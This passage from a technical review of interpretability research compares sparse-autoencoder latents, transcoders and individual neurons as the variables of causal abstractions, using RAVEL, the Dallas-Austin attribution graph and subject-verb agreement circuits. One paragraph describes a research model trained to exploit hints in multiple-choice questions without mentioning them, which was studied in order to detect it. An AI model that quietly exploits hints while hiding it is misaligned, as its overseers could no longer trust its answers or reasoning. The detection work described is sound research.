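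Makelov and colleagues report that these dictionaries exhibit superposition. The dictionaries' success therefore shows that overlapping directions don't always prevent clean edits. Each prompt has exactly one recipient, one giver and one order, so most combinations of directions never occur. This restricted kind of translation remains possible when few features are active at a time.

They then tested two kinds of SAE, one trained on prompts from the task and one on general web text. For each prompt, they searched for which active latents to remove and which to add from the other prompt, up to a fixed number, to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. This test is more lenient than constructive abstraction because it allows an attribute to have different latents in different prompts.

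Editing up to six latents in the task-specific SAEs could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. With the SAEs trained on web text, it was often necessary to edit 32 or more latents. Some of these edits removed almost the entire reconstruction, which comes close to swapping the whole activation.

For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained task-specific SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. The SAEs trained on web text gave about as much control over the task as these did, and ordinary task-specific SAEs gave much more. The researchers didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, and they note that better training might improve the results considerably.

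They also found a reason why an SAE can miss an attribute that matters. In one attention head, which moves information between tokens, the model uses both the giver's and the recipient's names, but the SAEs found latents for many recipients and few givers. The recipients' directions are slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more givers. An SAE reduces its reconstruction error more by representing a large component than a small one, regardless of how much each affects the output.

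### Newer models and dictionaries

Both GPT-2 studies used early dictionaries, and defenders of SAEs could reasonably expect later ones to do better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One part measures how well a method finds a given high-level variable in a network, and its variables include country, continent and language from RAVEL. The tests used Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with the public dictionaries GemmaScope and LlamaScope. A learned mask again selected the neurons and latents.

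The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Half of the test prompts are about the changed attribute and half are about another one.

| Variables | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
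| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

On average, the latents score slightly lower than the neurons in all six columns. In the best layer, they score one point higher for continent and language in Gemma, and lower in the other four columns. For country in Gemma, the best layer for latents is no better than swapping the whole activation.

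Other tasks in the benchmark give similar results, though DAS isn't always ahead. In multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, one high-level variable stores the position of the right answer. The best layer of Gemma-2-2B reached 93 per cent with DAS, 84 with neurons and 65 with latents. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, Gemma's best layer scored 35 per cent with DAS, 43 with neurons and 44 with latents. The researchers describe the Gemma results on this task as chance level and suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may store it in a non-linear form.

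*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods with non-linear components achieved substantial improvements. As with the Pythia models, the extra freedom makes a high score weaker evidence of a real match.

Results from 2026 give little support to the idea that SAEs only need better training. Most of these results use the version of RAVEL in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs. This version also transfers latents with a learned mask, but its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

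In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE scored 0.657 after training on a small sample and 0.641 after training on a hundred times as much data. These dictionaries are unusually dense, however, with about 1,300 to 1,400 latents active at once. *C²R* (2026) changed the training so that concepts split less often into several latents, but its RAVEL score stayed about the same. One of the dictionaries in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored higher, at 0.717 on Gemma-2-2B. Its cause score was 0.698 and its isolation score 0.736, so roughly three in ten interventions still failed on each measure.

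*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values scored between 0.57 and 0.62, close to fully trained ones, which raises a more basic doubt about what these scores mean. When a mask can include any of thousands of directions, some combination may be useful even if no single direction matches a feature. When Makelov and colleagues limited the number of latents an edit could change, random directions did clearly worse than latents trained on the task. A researcher who wants to know whether a concept has its own small cluster should therefore limit the cluster's size as well as measure the effect of changing it.

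### Additive effects on the wrong concepts

The remaining defence of the latents is that researchers may be choosing the wrong ones. Arad and others (2025) found that the latents that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. This could explain the weak results in the original RAVEL study, which selected latents by what they predict. This explanation is less convincing for the later studies, which trained their masks directly on the effects of interventions.

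Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) took account of this finding in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated 382,884 English sentences from a grammar that controls four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. Unlike country and continent, these concepts can occur in every combination, so an SAE can be trained on sentences in which each one varies while the others stay the same. They could also make two concepts correlated in the training data to test whether this made it harder for the SAEs to separate them.

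The SAEs did well on the usual correlational measures. Most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers needed at least ten latents per concept before adding more stopped helping much.

For the intervention test, the researchers estimated how much each latent contributes to the model's final representation of a concept and chose the latent that contributes most. They set this latent to five times its highest value in the training data, added back the reconstruction error, and used classifiers on the last layer to measure how much each concept changed. Selectivity is the size of the change in the target concept divided by the total size of the changes in all unrelated concepts.

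Standard SAEs had an average selectivity of 0.30 on Pythia-70M and 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B. At 0.25, the unrelated changes add up to four times the intended one. Each target has about eight unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "science", so a typical one changes about half as much as the target. Some latents were much more selective, and the best one on Gemma scored 1.16. Raising the correlation between two concepts in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 did not significantly change the overall pattern.

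Mueller, Lee and colleagues then steered with two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 means the sums predict the results perfectly. They conclude that the latents act on disjoint subspaces, but that this does not ensure that only one concept changes.

The second half of this conclusion is well supported, but additive effects are weak evidence for disjoint subspaces. In the layer that stores tone along (0.6, 0.8) and questions along (1, 0), adding a question raises the reading for tone by 0.6, adding positive tone raises it by 1, and adding both raises it by 1.6. The effects add exactly even though the directions overlap. Interference in a linear readout is always additive, so R² can be near 1 whether or not the directions overlap.

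Two features of the design also limit what we can conclude about separate clusters. First, the researchers changed one latent per concept, although they had found that a concept occupies many, and they pushed it well beyond its normal range. Second, they compared steering results only between different kinds of SAE. Without a supervised reference such as DAS, we can't tell how much of the side effect comes from the dictionary and how much from later layers that combine the concepts.

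Cho and colleagues tested the opposite kind of intervention in their July 2026 study by switching off single-word latents. Using 4,096 text samples of 128 tokens each, they compared the damage with that from switching off random latents of similar strength. The direct effect on the word was 13 to 30 times as large in late layers as in early ones. Removing early latents disrupted the layers that follow more than removing late ones did.

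If other latents make up for a missing LlamaScope latent, as Cho and colleagues found, an edit has to change several latents to have much effect. That could explain part of the weak result for Llama-3.1-8B in *MIB*. GemmaScope latents were more often necessary, but on Gemma-2-2B they still separated the facts about cities no better than neurons did. These findings are compatible because Cho and colleagues measured the effect on the latent's own word, and a latent that is necessary for one word can still affect many others when changed.

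## The capital of the state containing Dallas: replacing mechanisms with transcoders

Even if latents could serve as separate variables, a high-level model also needs mechanisms, which determine how its variables affect one another. Suppose a language model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A natural high-level model of this computation has three variables (city, state and capital) and two mechanisms, one that determines the state from the city and one that determines the capital from the state. This high-level model can be an abstraction of the network only if changing the network's representation of the state also changes the capital in its answer.

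### What lies between two SAEs

An SAE describes a network's state at one layer, and researchers can train a second SAE on a later layer. Between these layers, attention moves information from token to token, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a dense layer of neurons, transforms the information at each token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argue that SAEs can't describe how an MLP behaves in general, because a latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

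Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1), where A and B are the strengths of two latents in the earlier layer. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output by 1 if B is 1, but has no effect if B is 0. The effect of A on later latents therefore depends on B, and with thousands of neurons it can depend on every other active latent.

Researchers can still measure one latent's effect on another for a single input. They might find that a latent for Polish surnames helps activate a later latent in a particular sentence. But they wouldn't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames have this effect in other sentences.

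### An MLP rewritten as fixed weights

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE. It reads the MLP's input x and computes

- zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)
- TC(x) = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ

The target is the MLP's output, so the training loss is

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ zᵢ.

Suppose transcoders replace the MLPs in two layers. Latent i in the earlier layer adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j in the later layer reads the stream along eⱼ. The direct contribution of latent i to the input of latent j at the same token is

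zᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ).

The strength zᵢ varies with the text, but the weight dᵢ·eⱼ is a constant that researchers can calculate without running the model. For example, if a Dallas latent has a strength of 4 and its weight to a Texas latent is 0.5, it adds 2 to the Texas latent's input, whatever else is active. The nonlinearity is now in each latent, which adds up its inputs and is active only if the total is high enough.

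Attention heads can also carry a contribution from an earlier token s. Its size is

(attention to s) × (eⱼ·Vxₛ),

where V is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head and xₛ is the residual stream at s. How much attention s receives depends on the text, and Dunefsky and colleagues take it as given.

They tested how much they could learn from these weights by studying latents in GPT-2 small without looking at the text that activates them. For one latent, they traced contributions from semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between academic citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and confirmed this by looking at the texts that activated it most.

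### Transcoders compared with SAEs

The fixed weights don't seem to make the latents worse. Dunefsky and colleagues blindly inspected 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. They also replaced an MLP's output with each kind of reconstruction in three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At the same number of active latents, the transcoders damaged the models' predictions no more than the SAEs did, and often less. However, Dunefsky and colleagues had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, and they concede that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

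*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. They combined interpretable latents with low damage to the model better than SAEs did. But part of their better fit comes from the linear path, which has no latents to label.

For a particular behaviour, a few transcoder latents can replace many neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable neurons of one MLP, or the most variable latents of its transcoder, and switched off the rest. When they kept fewer than 24, the latents preserved more of this behaviour than the neurons did, although even the whole transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

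### One latent for several layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to use transcoders on every layer at once. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

- aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)
- ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists the strengths of the latents that read from it, and ŷₗ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. The matrix Dₖₗ contains the directions in which the latents of layer k write to layer l. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

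This design shortens causal chains. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen, because each layer amplified the same information. The CLT replaced them with latents in the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest CLTs had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

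As in the toy models of superposition, the fixed weights include interference weights between unrelated latents. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes names of games, and many led to apparently unrelated latents. Some very large positive weights connected latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

To filter out such connections, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents are active together. More of the top connections then made sense. But this filter would also remove a real mechanism in which one latent always prevents another from becoming active, because the two are never active together.

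### The full replacement and the replacement for one prompt

If we replace all the MLPs with a CLT and leave attention unchanged, we get a replacement model that runs on any text. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50 per cent of the time. The prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives this figure for CLTs.

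The agreement varies considerably between studies. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested transcoder-based replacement models at four scales and reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own tasks. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model performed almost as well when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image. CLTs and single-layer transcoders behaved very similarly in this test.

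Since the full replacement fails so often, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It differs from the full one in several ways:

- It uses the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt and holds them fixed.
- It also holds fixed the factors by which the model normalises its activations.
- At every layer and token, it adds back the reconstruction error as a constant. These constants are error nodes, which affect other parts of the model but have no causes of their own.

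The local model's activations and output match the original's exactly on that prompt. As with an SAE whose error is kept, this match isn't evidence for the latents. It also holds only for that prompt, because attention patterns and errors differ between prompts.

An attribution graph shows the causal structure of a local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible outputs, and each connection is weighted by one node's direct contribution to another. Latents that are inactive on the prompt don't appear, even if their suppression determines the answer. The researchers then remove the less influential nodes, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten.

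### From Texas to California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt about Dallas as its introductory example. The researchers used the CLT with 30 million latents to draw an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku and grouped related latents by hand. One latent in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas, a detail that doesn't matter for this prompt. In the graph, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, and the Texas group and a group for saying a capital together promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

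Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened but the group for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

The most direct test of the high-level model was to change the state from Texas to California. The researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the California latents. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas group and activated the California latents, and the language model answered "Sacramento". The experiments on the Kobe Bryant prompt in Claude 3 Sonnet lacked this test, because researchers only switched latents off.

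The interventions were stronger than a simple swap of values. To suppress a group, the researchers set its latents to a negative multiple of their original values, although JumpReLU never produces negative values. Ameisen and colleagues write that latents added from another prompt often need values well above their typical ones. Swaps to places other than US states sometimes required even larger values.

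In an example with invented numbers, the state contributes 1 to Austin's score, 0.4 through the Texas latents and 0.6 through error nodes, and the direct route from Dallas adds another 0.5. If we set the Texas latents to 0 and give the California latents their normal strength, Austin scores 1.1 and Sacramento only 0.4. If we instead flip the sign of the Texas latents and double the California latents, Austin falls to 0.7 and Sacramento rises to 0.8, so the answer changes even though the latents carry less than half of the state's effect.

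The swap is therefore good evidence that the state affects the answer, but it doesn't show that these latents are the whole variable for the state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related point that the graph directly explains the replacement model, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so this part of the evidence doesn't depend on the replacement's output.

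Some of the other agreement between graph and intervention is automatic, because with attention held fixed, changing a latent changes the input to the latents it directly writes to by the amount the graph predicts. Only the later effects, including the final answer, test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also selected cases that worked, and they say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

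### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an attribution graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens.

The table gives both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each dictionary has 10 million latents in total.

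| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If error nodes supply 20 per cent of the input at every step, a path of two steps retains 64 per cent of its influence and a path of four steps only 41 per cent. In a graph for another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising the completeness scores in the table to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. These values are close to the two replacement scores, which suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mainly from shorter paths.

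Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers completeness further. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70.

Neither score measures how well the local model predicts interventions on the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The rank correlation between a latent's influence on other latents, according to the graph, and the measured effect of switching it off was 0.72. They also made matching changes in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better.

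### Steps that disappear

The shorter paths also draw the most criticism. A CLT latent in an early layer can write the results of later steps directly, so the graph may omit steps that the network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose true mechanism is known. The CLT replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour.

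The sparsity penalty can favour this. For each active latent, the CLT's penalty is proportional to

tanh(c|dᵢ|aᵢ),

where |dᵢ| is the length of all its writing directions taken together and c is a constant. Imagine a network whose first layer turns Dallas into Texas and whose second layer turns Texas into Austin. A faithful transcoder uses two latents. If each has strength 1 and a writing direction of length 1, and c is 1, the penalty is 2 tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. Alternatively, a single latent can read Dallas, write Texas in the first layer and write Austin in the second. Its combined direction has length √2, so the penalty is tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89, with the same reconstruction.

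The two versions differ under intervention. If we replace Texas with California between the layers, the real network outputs Sacramento. The single latent reads Dallas before the replacement, so it still writes Austin. This CLT would match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs but be wrong about the one mechanism that the high-level model is supposed to explain.

The incentive to merge the steps is limited, because the single-latent solution needs a separate latent for every city. The faithful solution can use the same Texas latent in the second layer for both Dallas and Houston, so a dictionary with a limited number of latents might keep the two steps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the CLT found the Texas step. It also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues treat as a shortcut that the model uses alongside the two-step route. But a CLT that merges steps could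 produce the same connections even if the model had no shortcut.

In an online discussion of this criticism, Georg Lange considered whether unusual inputs would expose an unfaithful CLT. He thought this test might also work for real language models, but regarded faithfulness as a stronger requirement than matching outputs. For example, one program could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and their outputs would match on every input. He also argued that a one-layer CLT can't be faithful to a circuit with two separate steps, even if it reproduces the circuit's behaviour perfectly.

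Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem in 2025. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph hid. They think shorter paths are easier to understand and less likely to break when one latent is missing, but increase the risk that the replacement works differently from the original. They treat the graphs as hypotheses that need testing with interventions.

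Their measurements don't show that separate transcoders are clearly more faithful than CLTs. With both kinds, the effects of interventions were about equally close in direction to those in the original model. Separate transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the intervention, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. These are averages, so a CLT could still have merged the steps behind a particular answer.

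### Attention

Because the attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it can leave out the decisive step entirely. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The completeness score doesn't reflect this gap, because it counts only error nodes as missing.

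Existing extensions cover part of the problem. The formula of Dunefsky and colleagues accounts for the information that a head moves, and other researchers have trained SAEs on attention outputs and used latents to explain attention patterns. Before normalisation, a head's attention from token t to token s has the form xₜ·Mxₛ, where M is a fixed matrix. If latents make up both activations, this expands into

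Σ zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ·Mdⱼ),

summed over all pairs of a latent i at t and a latent j at s. The weights are again fixed, but they now belong to pairs. With 235 active latents at each token, the average for Haiku's largest CLT, one head has about 55,000 pairs for every two tokens. Several heads may also share the work, so studying them one at a time could be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training dictionaries for attention layers or replacing those layers altogether, and they consider this one of the most important directions for future work.

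### Open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now apply these methods to open models. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* draws attribution graphs for models with existing transcoders and lets users set latents to chosen values. Another library, *CLT-Forge* (2026), trains new CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours.

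Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection includes ready-made CLTs. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, applied them to a version of Gemma 3 1B that they had trained to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The altered model's accuracy was 98 per cent with hints and 38 per cent without. The CLTs had been trained on the original model, so Singhal and Kumar used them to detect anomalies in the altered one. A CLT trained on one network doesn't necessarily replace another faithfully, even one that started as a copy of the first.

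The Dallas result doesn't seem to depend on Claude or on transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) obtained similar results in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the model's own MLP neurons.

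## Subject–verb agreement: circuits in latents and circuits in neurons

A language model that continues "The secretary near the cars" must choose the singular verb "has", although the nearest noun is plural. Researchers have used this task, subject–verb agreement, to compare circuits of latents with circuits of neurons. A circuit is a small set of a network's variables and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. If each high-level variable had a few neurons of its own, we could build a constructive abstraction of the network without an SAE.

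The usual test has four types of sentence.

| Type | Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

The natural high-level model has a single intermediate variable, the grammatical number of the subject, which determines the form of the verb.

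### The first comparison

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, each with 64 times as many latents as its input has dimensions. The nodes of their circuits are latents and reconstruction errors at particular positions in the text.

To score a node, they used pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A node's effect is the change in m after an interchange intervention on that node alone, with one prompt of the pair as the base and the other as the source. Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they estimated the effect as

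(slope of m with respect to the node) × (value on the source − value on the base).

The slope can vary from one value to the other, so they averaged it over ten points between them, a method called integrated gradients. They scored connections between nodes with a similar approximation, and kept the nodes and connections that scored above a threshold.

They then tested each circuit by fixing every node outside it at its average over the task's sentences:

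faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no circuit) / (m of the full model − m with no circuit).

"No circuit" means that every node is at its average. For example, if m is 4 for the full model, 0 with no circuit and 3 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. To test completeness, they did the reverse, averaging the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network alone. The best completeness score is 0, because the rest of the network should then be unable to choose the verb. (In the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a high completeness score was good.)

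In the circuit of latents, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Setting a few of those nodes to their average values eliminated the performance, while the same effect required hundreds of neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the latents as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

The count of 100 nodes understates how much information the latent circuits use, because some of these nodes are reconstruction errors. An error node contains a whole vector, while a latent or a neuron is a single number. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of the activations. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits no longer came close to full performance. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The completeness result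 is more convincing, because replacing a few latents with their average values eliminated the performance even with all error nodes left in place.

A circuit small enough for a person to read accounts for much less of the model's behavior. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and faithfulness fell to 0.21. The circuit's early latents detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Other latents detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry that number to the end of the clause. The circuit shares many nodes with the one for prepositional phrases, which is harmless because both constructions need the same high-level variable.

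Marks and colleagues also tried to remove one concept and keep another. They trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its output matched the profession in 61.9 per cent of cases and the gender in 87.4 per cent. The ideal figure for gender would be 50 per cent. After a person removed the latents that seemed irrelevant to the profession, the figures were 88.5 per cent for profession and 54.0 per cent for gender. A comparison using neurons instead of latents gave 75.5 and 73.2 per cent.

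### What counts as a neuron

These results depend on the definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the term for any coordinate of an activation vector, including the coordinates of an MLP's output. An MLP first computes a layer of hidden neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and then multiplies their values by a matrix to produce its output.

Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. A single active hidden neuron typically changes nearly all of the output coordinates, so a circuit made of these coordinates may need thousands of nodes to describe what one hidden neuron does.

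Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on this model with the hidden neurons, using 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar performance. The likely reason, they point out, is that the nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to align features with single neurons. Nothing comparable favors aligning features with single output coordinates.

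With integrated gradients, the circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than those of latents. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching the scoring method to RelP, which computes slopes in a simplified copy of the network where attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity are fixed at their values on the prompt. They used the copy only to score the nodes and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

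A hidden neuron in Llama has the value σ(g) × g × u, where g and u are two weighted sums of its input and σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 2 and u is 3, σ(g) is about 0.88 and the neuron's value is about 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. With σ(g) held fixed, the slope with respect to g is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, so the contribution of g is 2 × 2.64 = 5.28. The contribution of u is also 5.28, which makes the total twice the neuron's value, so RelP halves both contributions. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients as used here.

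About 200 of the model's 458,752 hidden neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two text positions as two nodes. Latents from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs did no better at the same circuit size, even though their circuits could include error nodes. Neurons leave no reconstruction error because they are the network's own variables.

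The SAEs came from the LlamaScope family, whose latents Cho and colleagues found to be largely redundant, so a better dictionary might have outperformed the neurons. Arora and colleagues partly answer this objection with tests on two Gemma 2 models and their GemmaScope SAEs. The neurons remained competitive there, and a dictionary with four times as many latents made little difference.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues removed connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to hold faithfulness above 80 per cent. Nobody could read such a circuit as a list of mechanisms, and they concede that even the neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

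The tests also cover only the first of the three steps in building a constructive abstraction. Fixing the other neurons at their averages shows that we can drop them for this task, but not which of the remaining neurons represent the subject's number. An average over the task's sentences also preserves whatever those sentences have in common. If every sentence stops just before a verb, neurons that represent "a verb comes next" keep roughly the right value and so don't appear in the circuit.

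### Capitals, sums and opposites

Arora and colleagues came closer to identifying clusters when they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. Those 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

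They multiplied the values in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capitals of other states. The group for the concept of a state had no such effect. On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

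This is weaker evidence than the swap of Texas for California in Haiku, because scaling a group doesn't show that it encodes which state it is. The groups are also less specific than their names. The Dallas group consists of two neurons, one responding mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The second could just as well belong to the Texas group.

Addition provides a better example of separate clusters. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depends on a digit of the answer. They found strongly selective neurons for every possible last digit. As a check, they searched for neurons that depend on the remainder after dividing the answer by each number from 2 to 9. They found only two, one for division by 2 and one for division by 5, and the last digit determines both of those remainders.

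They also found neurons for the tens digit, though these were noisier and may represent the approximate size of the sum. The published lists for the two digits appear to share no neurons, so a high-level model with one variable for each digit might map each variable to a separate cluster. However, the lists contain only the most selective neurons, and nobody has tested this mapping with interchange interventions.

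When the task was to name the opposite of a word such as "hot" in one of nine languages, hundreds of neurons depended strongly on the language and tens on the word or on the property it describes, such as temperature. No single neuron controlled the output language, and none represented "opposite" in every prompt. At least one neuron, in layer 22, is on the lists for both Chinese and words about size, so the clusters for language and property would overlap there.

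In a final task, the model inferred a user's gender from a remark on a topic such as lifting weights. Arora and colleagues found neurons with relevant descriptions, but they found no fixed position in the text where the model stores the inference.

### Neurons with several jobs

A neuron in a small circuit for one task can still be polysemantic across tasks. This is an inference that Arora and colleagues don't draw, but several of their results support it.

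One agreement neuron, in layer 19, has negative values for plural subjects in English and positive values for Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". This neuron can belong to the cluster for grammatical number if the high-level model covers only English agreement, but it may be needed in both clusters if we add a variable for those Spanish and Portuguese verbs. Another neuron, in layer 30, is on the list for sums that end in 1 and also helps distinguish English from Russian prompts in the opposites task.

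Arora and colleagues removed twelve neurons from their circuits by hand because these neurons contributed to every dataset at many positions and, in the researchers' judgment, provided no useful information about particular tasks. Yet seven of the twelve are among the neurons whose contributions distinguish prompts about non-binary users from the others. The largest contributor among them accounts for roughly a tenth of the output score on average. Removing the twelve makes the circuits easier to read but less complete, and every task's circuit would share some neurons if they were restored.

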